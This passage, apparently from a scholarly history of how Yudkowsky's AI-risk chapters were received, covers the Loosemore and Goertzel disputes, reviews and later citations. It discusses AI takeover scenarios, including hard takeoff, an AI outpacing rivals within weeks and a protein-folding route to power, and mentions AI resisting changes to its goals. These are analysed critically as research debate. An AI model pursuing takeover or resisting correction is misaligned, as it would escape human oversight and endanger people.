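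The argument then turned to credentials. Loosemore named several psychologists who he said shared his doubts, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. Yudkowsky looked up two of the people Loosemore had mentioned, found no work by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. This was a poor check, because Loosemore had mentioned one of the two, Philip Johnson-Laird, as someone whose work he criticised.

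Specialists were also less united than Yudkowsky implied. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) describes a dispute between leading researchers. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer had found that the conjunction effect disappeared when people estimated how many of 200 women fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied that asking for numbers doesn't stop people from relying on heuristics.

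On 26 August, Loosemore (2006) reposted his May criticism in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. The dispute ended that month when Yudkowsky banned him from the list. Loosemore had suggested asking an outside expert to decide who was right, and he later said that Yudkowsky banned him to prevent this. His critics blamed the ban on his conduct and accused him of dishonesty, which he denied. Whatever the reason for the ban, it stopped Loosemore from replying on the list, so the end of the discussion isn't evidence that Yudkowsky had won the argument.

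### What changed before publication

Yudkowsky had revised the section on the conjunction fallacy by his draft of 31 August 2006. The May draft reported that 85% of 142 students chose the feminist bank teller when they saw only two statements. The August draft instead uses the version with eight statements and 88 students. In it, Yudkowsky also mentions Loosemore's proposed reading, rejects it, citing a 2002 study, and restores the bet on the die, which he had cut from an earlier draft. The printed chapter keeps these changes.

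The new passage answers Loosemore's first objection, but it is unclear whether he prompted it. The date fits, but Yudkowsky doesn't name him, and the objection was so familiar that another reader could have raised it, or Yudkowsky could have decided to address it himself. The wider point about separate reasons for one conclusion had no visible effect.

Hibbard's influence on the AI chapter is easier to see. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 proposal, the smiley faces and the comparison with the Army's network that Hibbard had called unfair, but he added a footnote to the printed chapter citing both men's replies, as he had promised. The footnote was useful because few readers of an edited volume can look up a criticised author's response.

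In the August draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) thanks Hibbard for his comments. He also thanks Eric Baum, the researcher Hibbard had recommended as a better person to quote in defence of reinforcement learning.

Many readers may never have seen the final text. The free copy on Yudkowsky's website, Yudkowsky (2007), is still labeled "Draft for Global Catastrophic Risks".

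## Published reviews and readers' responses

*Global Catastrophic Risks* has 22 chapters, and reviewers in journals and magazines gave little space to Yudkowsky's two. Bloggers and forum users wrote the longer responses, and several of them knew him or had worked with his institute.

### Reviews of the 2008 book

Seth Baum's *Review of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (eds.), Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009) fills two pages of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, gives each of Yudkowsky's chapters one sentence. He writes that the first reviews the psychology of bias that Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others pioneered. On the second, he says that AI is very hard to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if it is "Friendly", protect people from all the other risks in the book.

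Baum doesn't name Yudkowsky or anyone else who wrote the 13 chapters on particular risks. He calls the book an invaluable resource, but finds that several chapters have missing references and that some are "clearly more authoritative than others", without saying which. He is particularly glad that the editors included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support, and thinks ignoring such risks might be dangerous.

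Baum endorsed the topic rather than the argument. He had no room to ask whether an AI could improve itself in weeks, and his lack of criticism means little because he did not criticise any chapter individually. He strongly agreed with the book's message that no topic is more important today, so he was more open to speculative risks than many academics would have been. He regretted that the book had no chapter on methods of collecting expert opinion, but his one sentence on the biases chapter did not mention that Yudkowsky opens it with an expert whose careful estimate may be badly wrong.

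The publisher of Bostrom and Ćirković's book quoted two other reviews. The *Nature* reviewer thought the book "works well", just before the remark about peer-reviewed information. The *Natural Hazards Observer* reviewer found it remarkably entertaining and called it "risk assessment meets science fiction". Web searches find these quotations but not the full reviews, so it is unclear whether either reviewer discussed Yudkowsky. The comparison with science fiction could be praise for the style or a polite way of doubting chapters like the one on AI.

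The American Spectator, a conservative US magazine, published a more sceptical review, *Risky Business*. Treder (2009), in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*, identifies the reviewer as Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University. Lerner calls the essays "learned and generally balanced" but concludes that accepting some risk, even of catastrophe, is better than pursuing grand plans to make the species safe forever.

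Lerner names Yudkowsky and quotes him twice. The first quotation is a joke version of Moore's Law, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Lerner uses it to introduce the danger of rogue scientists and angry teenagers, but Yudkowsky worried mainly about well-meaning people who build an AI with the wrong goals.

The second quotation, "perhaps breakout technology leads to catastrophic runaway technology", may not be Yudkowsky's. Lerner offers it as an answer to Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. Readers describing Bostrom and Ćirković's book on Goodreads place both that question and runaway technologies in Frank Wilczek's chapter. If Lerner did confuse Wilczek with Yudkowsky, he probably hadn't read the AI chapter very closely.

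Treder complained that Lerner's politics and doubts about climate science had left little room in the review for the other risks. The complaint is fair about AI, which Lerner mentions only briefly, as a possible source of new weapons. But Treder had co-written the book's chapter on nanotechnology, so he had his own reasons to want a fuller review.

In *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study of Bostrom's influence, the University of Oxford lists the 2008 book among his research and treats its publication as proof of quality, arguing that publishers of this kind don't accept work below an internationally recognised standard. Oxford's own press published the book, and the director of its own institute edited it. The case study also names *New Scientist*, CNN and three other outlets that covered the July 2008 conference at which Yudkowsky spoke, but they were reporting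 on the conference, not reviewing a chapter.

### Contributors, friends and other readers

Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, said on the economics site Econlib (2008) that the book was fun but "ultimately failed to scare me". Only nuclear war worried him, and he saw no clear reason to think that any of the other dangers, including AI, threatened his life more than air travel did.

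Caplan still thought such risks worth studying. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000, which he considered good pay for a couple of months' research. The calculation counts only people now alive, and a commenter objected that extinction would also prevent a future that could last billions of years. The same commenter estimated the risk of death from AI to be orders of magnitude higher than that from flying. Neither gave reasons for his estimate of the danger from AI. Caplan, a contributor to the book, remained calm after reading Yudkowsky's chapter but did not say where he thought its argument went wrong.

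In a blog post titled *Book review*, Peter McCluskey (2008) called the AI chapter probably the most important in the collection, because few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes. He found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but he thought the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depended only weakly on speed. He didn't mention in the review that he had commented on the draft.

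His defence of the chapter concedes too little. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. If their AIs' abilities double every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as the rival's, but if they double every five years, it is only about 7% more capable. The leader might still win in the slower case through money or secrecy, but its rivals would have years to catch up. Yudkowsky's advice to concentrate on the first AI is much harder to defend if progress is slow.

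The blogger Ben Casnocha recommended a draft of the biases chapter in 2007, before it was published, as the best introduction to its subject. He called Yudkowsky a friend and had received the draft from him. In *Heuristics and Biases*, Casnocha also applies the chapter to business, where an investor in a start-up has to consider the chance that customers, staff and lenders all do what the plan requires, and the chance that at least one essential thing goes wrong.

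In August 2007, during a crisis in the credit markets, the finance writer Yves Smith recommended the draft as a "very useful primer" in Naked Capitalism's *On Cognitive Biases and Markets*. Smith quotes the passages on flood plains and overconfidence, and suggests that people are "hard wired" to underestimate rare disasters. Smith mentions no friendship like Casnocha's, so this is better evidence than Casnocha's praise that a stranger could find the chapter clear and useful. But Smith applied the chapter to markets and not to human extinction, so the recommendation is evidence only about the psychology.

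The discussion under Smith's post also raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky's premise that any catastrophe will probably be a mistake. An anonymous commenter argued that investors take risks because it is in their rational interest. Smith had just explained that hedge-fund managers earn large fees when their bets succeed and usually lose nothing when they fail. Such managers might take a risk they fully understand. A company building AI might do the same if it expected to keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

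On Goodreads, a reader in 2013 called the biases chapter "brilliant" but found the essays on specific threats less compelling. Later readers disagreed about the book's treatment of AI. In 2017 one wished the AI chapter had been longer, and in 2022 another listed it among the book's eight best. A reader in 2023 considered the book "very tame" on AI, while Mark Huisjes thought it too pessimistic in 2024. These few readers chose to post reviews, so their opinions may not be typical.

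Huisjes argued that stories of a rapid AI takeover nearly always depend on an almost magical technology that nobody has discovered yet, and that thinking quickly wouldn't help an AI discover it. Even a blue diode, he suggested, takes endless experiments and a large industrial base, which an AI without a body would lack. The AI in Yudkowsky's protein-folding example avoids part of this problem by using commercial laboratories. It would still have to wait for the results, and if the first design failed, it could lose its lead of a few days.

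### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The most detailed of these criticisms came from Ben Goertzel, one of the people Yudkowsky thanks in the AI chapter. Goertzel (2010) wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in response to commenters who had told him that his own AI project, OpenCog, could kill everyone. He was both a colleague and a competitor. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, although the only research he directed was OpenCog. He was still an adviser when he wrote the post.

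By the "Scary Idea", Goertzel meant the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument that this was likely. So he put one together himself from claims he had often heard from people around the Institute:

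1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself very quickly and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

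Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, because they had taken many forms and changed throughout history. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level. He had no strong opinion on the fourth claim and hoped that experiments with early AIs would help him form one.

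His point about values is weaker than it looks, because all the values he had in mind were those of human beings, who, as Yudkowsky argues, share one basic design. An AI might lack something that every human society has taken for granted, so we can't judge from history how well its values would turn out. AI could also approach human ability gradually and then improve very fast.

Goertzel was right, however, that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. In his summary, an AI without a provably friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, which will probably lead to an AI that doesn't keep humans around. If "probably" means 70% each time, the chance of both is 49%, which isn't "highly likely", although it would be an excellent reason not to go ahead. For the chance of both to be 90%, each step would have to be about 95% likely.

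He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He proposed first building simple AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their behavior. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over them. Developers have since built and studied simple AIs in roughly this way. Yudkowsky would reply with the lesson of his tank story, that tests on weak AIs might not reveal how a powerful one would behave.

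A 2010 post titled *Ben Goertzel* shared Goertzel's criticism on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded. One reader then searched the AI chapter for the missing argument and reported finding little like it. The nearest passages were Yudkowsky's remark that AI is the hardest of the book's risks to discuss and his opinion that sharp jumps in intelligence are likely. The reader thought this "pretty vague".

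That is a fair description of the chapter as an argument for the Scary Idea, but Yudkowsky mainly argues for a weaker claim, that builders have no right to assume their AI will be friendly. He gives no overall probability of disaster. The people who told Goertzel he was about to kill everyone were therefore much more certain than the Institute's most prominent academic publication justified.

Goertzel also named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views well and didn't accept the Scary Idea. He gives no source for this, and it is least clear for Bostrom, who had called AI arguably the main challenge to humanity's future. The University of Oxford case study, from 2013 or later, lists Bostrom as a member of the Institute's advisory board. If Goertzel was right, Bostrom could support the Institute and publish Yudkowsky's chapter without sharing its supporters' confidence.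 Goertzel himself had a connection with the Institute but didn't share that confidence. Such a connection is a reason to treat praise cautiously, but it doesn't imply agreement.

The two sides continued their discussion in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which began with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. Luke Muehlhauser was by then the Institute's executive director.

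### The ethics chapter

A general web search finds no reviews of the Cambridge handbook that discuss the ethics chapter, only pages from the publisher, booksellers, library catalogues and the authors. Journal databases might contain such a review. The Institute announced the chapter in MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which reproduces the abstract and links to the text.

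The fullest response is the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 draft, where many readers already knew Yudkowsky's ideas. In *LINK*, one reader called the draft an excellent paper and offered three small corrections, including a missing word. Another had skimmed it and found nothing particularly new. A third agreed and described it as a survey article, which is reasonable for a handbook.

The most substantial complaint was about the part on unusual minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss minds that think faster or copy themselves, and the reader pointed out that people already have good metaphors for both. Human comparisons break down more seriously when minds merge. The chapter doesn't discuss merging, though it is almost a cliché in science fiction. The omission matters because the chapter's principles compare one being with another. If two AIs merged, someone would have to decide whether either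 had died, and whether the result was bound by promises only one of them had made.

Another reader commented on the chapter's advice to answer people who ask whether AIs will be good or evil with "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" The reader suggested that a common answer would be "the one(s) we are most likely to get". Pope pressed this question in 2023, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer it, because someone who wants to know how dangerous AI will be needs to know which designs people will build.

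## Citations, textbooks and official use

In February 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed 35 works citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI, including articles in *Science and Engineering Ethics* and *Ethics and Information Technology*. That month it also listed 70 works citing *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers.

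Both figures are probably far too low. SciVal, a research database owned by Elsevier, counted 427 citations of Chalmers's paper in August 2026, about six times PhilArchive's figure. Eighteen months of new publications explain some of the gap, but most of it probably exists because PhilArchive concentrates on philosophy, while much of the writing about AI risk is in computer science or online reports. PhilArchive's figure of 35 covers only the AI chapter, so it can't be used to rank the three chapters.

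Databases also count a citing work once, whether its author discusses the chapter at length or only mentions it in a list. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the AI chapter six times in the first two sections of *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, their attempt to list every way AI could end civilisation. One citation is in a list of works on AI safety. Another looks like a mistake, because the sentence describes research by Roman Yampolskiy. The other four use specific ideas from Yudkowsky, such as an AI that improves itself within days or weeks.

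A leading AI textbook also cites the chapter twice, once for an argument and once in passing. That makes five of the eight citations substantive. Both works deal directly with AI risk, so the share of substantive citations is probably lower among citing works in general.

### Russell and Norvig's textbook

The third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* probably gave Yudkowsky's argument its largest academic audience. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reports that 1,200 universities used the book and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. A forum post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces an early passage in which Russell and Norvig mention the concern that AI should really be friendly. They cite Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's 2008 paper, and say they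 will return to the subject in chapter 26.

There they discuss six risks. Five of them, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each, while the end of the human race gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig describe three ways in which an AI could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It could misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack.
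- Its designers could give it the wrong goal. An AI told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, because people will always find some way to suffer.
- It could learn to behave in ways nobody intended. Russell and Norvig consider this the most serious danger, and the only one unique to AI.

Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky's chapter when discussing unintended learning, for its advice to design friendliness in from the start while recognising that the design may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. This is a fair summary, but they then conclude that the problem is one of "mechanism design", in which AI systems evolve under checks and balances and have goals that stay friendly as the systems change.

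Checks and balances fit poorly with Yudkowsky's chapter. He wanted an AI with no wish to hurt people and rejected safeguards that a smarter AI could defeat. If an AI could far surpass humans within weeks, the people or machines meant to restrain it might be too slow. Russell and Norvig's version, which relies on checks and balances, makes more sense if AI improves gradually.

They also explain why fixed goals would be dangerous. A powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that could revise its values might notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and decide that it could kill people for the same reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Archimedes to make a point similar to the 1800 example, in a draft dated a year after the textbook's third edition. Because the textbook's version came first, the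 resemblance is poor evidence that the chapters influenced the textbook.

The chapter gave Russell and Norvig a source for Friendly AI, but they were already interested in the subject and aware of the danger. Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion.

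In January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* credited Yudkowsky with the term but explained the idea by quoting the paragraph about him in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

### Chalmers and the philosophers

PhilArchive lists Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) among the works that cite the AI chapter, but Chalmers relies more visibly on Yudkowsky's other writing. In discussing whether an intelligence explosion will happen, he quotes a 1996 web article by Yudkowsky on computer speed and recommends a 2007 piece classifying ideas about the singularity. He refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a much longer treatment of how to give an AI good values. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked people to link to the new AI chapter instead.

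Chalmers says he had been interested in the subject since his student days, and that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, led him to think about it further. Two years after Oxford published Yudkowsky's chapter, he wrote that most discussion of the subject since Good had taken place outside universities.

His argument is more formal than Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Suppose each generation of AI can design a successor whose ability is greater by a factor δ. After *n* generations, ability has grown by δⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes

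n = ln 100 / ln δ

generations. If each generation is 10% better than the last, that is 49 generations.

This depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits this could fail. A 10% improvement might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, this is a chain reaction with k at about 0.5.

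Chalmers is also more cautious than Yudkowsky about time. He allows decades for AI to go from just above human ability to far above it, though he thinks years is a reasonable guess. He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, because people or AIs may decide not to build anything more intelligent. Someone could accept all this and still reject Yudkowsky's claim that an AI might make that jump in weeks.

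Chalmers's paper set off a substantial debate. His *The Singularity: A Reply* acknowledges 26 contributions to a symposium about it. This shows that academic philosophers were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, but they were responding to an article by a prominent philosopher, so it is little evidence of what they thought of Yudkowsky's chapter.

### Later writing on AI risk

Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's warning against making claims about "all possible minds". He takes the quotation from a chapter published by Springer in 2012, but Yudkowsky gives the same advice in the 2008 chapter. Müller uses the warning to question much of the work on AI risk. He argues that if we can't generalise about all possible minds, we should be even more careful about all possible intelligent systems, some of which might have no goals.

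This is a good objection to the assumption that a superintelligence must pursue a goal. It also applies to Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process, which by definition has a target.

Müller credits other familiar ideas to later works, citing a 2014 article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom on making AI friendly and a 2012 article by Bostrom for the claim that intelligence and ethical motivation are independent. None of the three chapters is in his reference list, although the ethics chapter covers both the ordinary ethics of AI and the study of existential risk, two fields that Müller complains are growing apart. Anders Sandberg, a contributor to Müller's book, asks whether a computer emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer, which is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's discussion of moral status.

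Turchin and Denkenberger give the 2008 chapter much more prominence. They call it and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "canonical", and compare their other scenarios with the timeline they take from these two works. In that timeline, AI becomes steadily more powerful until one system can improve itself, quickly outperforms its rivals and becomes a world government. Yudkowsky was less definite. He thought sharp jumps were only more likely than not, and said he expected a first-mover effect.

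Their list also includes company owners who knowingly risk disaster for profit, much like the hedge-fund managers Yves Smith described. If many companies did this, the total risk could be large even if each company thought its own risk was small.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was probably the most important way these ideas reached a wider public. A wiki entry titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky* reports that Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky in the book's acknowledgements and quotes him in the text. The entry is unsympathetic to both men and isn't a strong source, but Bostrom is unlikely to have ignored his co-author.

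*Superintelligence* also replaced the AI chapter as an introduction. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the US charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends the book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it. As a shorter alternative, it suggests two blog posts by Tim Urban that largely summarise the book. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's ethics chapter also recommends *Superintelligence*.

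### Oxford's claim of impact

In 2014, the UK assessed university research, partly by its effects outside academia. The University of Oxford submitted a case study on Bostrom's work under philosophy and classed its impact as political. Oxford claimed that his research on existential risk had considerably influenced policy and made the public more aware of such risks.

Oxford listed the 2008 book as one of four works of underlying research for its case study. The case study mentions AI only once, in a list of the book's subjects, between nanotechnology and social collapse. It doesn't name Yudkowsky, though it mentions other participants in the 2008 conference, where he gave two talks.

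Most of the evidence for influence on policy is a list of organisations that Bostrom advised, including the US State Department, the defence company BAE Systems and the World Economic Forum. The list shows that officials and companies wanted to hear from him, but rarely what they did differently afterwards. For example, he advised a Royal Society meeting on biomedical risk in 2009, and a US presidential commission on bioethics later received the meeting's report. In the passage Oxford quotes, the commission says only that its day of discussion had been rich in input about values and risk.

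The best evidence of interest is the £900,000 that the insurer Amlin contributed to a joint research project with Bostrom's institute after he advised the company, but the project was about systemic risk. Figures for public attention, such as the 1.2 million people who read a BBC article in one day in April 2013, measure interest in Bostrom and his subject rather than in any chapter of the book.

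Oxford also cited Bostrom's seat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board as one way he used his ideas to give practical advice. It described the Institute as bringing "rational analysis and rational strategy" to humanity's challenges, again without mentioning AI. The case study is therefore good evidence that Oxford valued the collection, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of Yudkowsky's contributions.

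Oxford says that Bostrom's research covers biases in how people think about risk, but its main example differs from those in Yudkowsky's chapter on biases. That example is the *anthropic shadow*, which Bostrom, Ćirković and Sandberg described in 2010. People can exist only where no recent catastrophe has prevented their existence, so the historical record may make some disasters look rarer than they are. Better reasoning habits wouldn't remove this problem, because the evidence is incomplete.

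### How historians place the chapters

Burden and colleagues treat Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two main figures in what they call the beginning of formal work on AI existential safety. They think Yudkowsky helped move the subject from speculation about the future towards decision theory and mathematics. As evidence, they cite *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, both published by the Institute itself. They cite none of the three chapters in their account of either man.

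They do describe several ideas that resemble arguments in the 2008 chapter, and credit them to other people:

| Argument in the 2008 AI chapter | Similar idea in the history | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gives an AI abilities but not motives | *Orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goal | Bostrom |
| An AI that can rewrite itself need not want to change its goals | Resistance to goal change, one of several "drives" | Omohundro |
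| An AI can achieve its stated goal with terrible results | *Perverse instantiation* | Bostrom |

Bostrom and Omohundro did not necessarily take these ideas from the chapter. Omohundro's paper appeared in the same year, and Bostrom had published his paperclip example in 2003. A historian may also prefer to cite the work that gave an idea its current name. The orthogonality thesis is easier to discuss and makes a more precise claim than the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

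Burden and colleagues treat *Superintelligence* as the culmination of this period and suggest that its publicity may have helped research and funding grow afterwards. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online history, instead emphasises organisations. It describes 2000 to 2012 as the period when AI safety groups formed, with close links to transhumanism.

The claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives has probably spread further than the three chapters' other arguments, reaching AI textbooks, philosophy and research on catastrophic risk, though scholars often cite Bostrom for it. The argument for a very fast rise in intelligence has also spread, but readers could also find it in Chalmers or Bostrom.

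The biases chapter's influence is harder to trace, partly because a scholar who learned about the Linda experiment from it would normally cite Tversky and Kahneman. Its clearest known uses are on blogs about business and finance. The ethics chapter came out in the same year as *Superintelligence*. Russell and Norvig, Müller, and Burden and colleagues do not use its discussion of moral status in their accounts of AI risk, but it may have had more influence among philosophers who study the moral status of machines.

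### What a citation can't separate

Scholars also cite work by Yudkowsky that no university press published, so they did not need an academic imprint to cite him. Chalmers cited a web article and a web document, and Burden and colleagues cited two of the Institute's own publications. Oxford University Press's imprint may still have helped the AI chapter with more cautious readers, but there is no identical chapter without it for comparison.

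Yudkowsky's online readership makes the comparison harder. All three chapters are free online, and the licence on his own copies of the AI chapter and the biases chapter lets anyone distribute them unchanged. The free copies of the 2008 chapters name the Oxford book at the top, so a scholar could read one online and cite the book without opening it. The AI chapter also has a Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, made from the August 2006 draft.

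Russell and Norvig cited the chapter in 2010, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, so the book can't have led them to it. But Turchin and Denkenberger wrote after the book came out, and four of their six early citations of the chapter also name the book. They might have cited Yudkowsky because his argument persuaded them, because Bostrom led them to it, or because other researchers already treated both works as standard.

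A rise in citations after 2014 wouldn't settle the question either, because neural networks were improving rapidly and research on AI safety was growing at the same time. Some influence also goes uncited. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, give no source when they list the danger of an AI that fills the universe with smiley faces after people tell it to maximise happiness.
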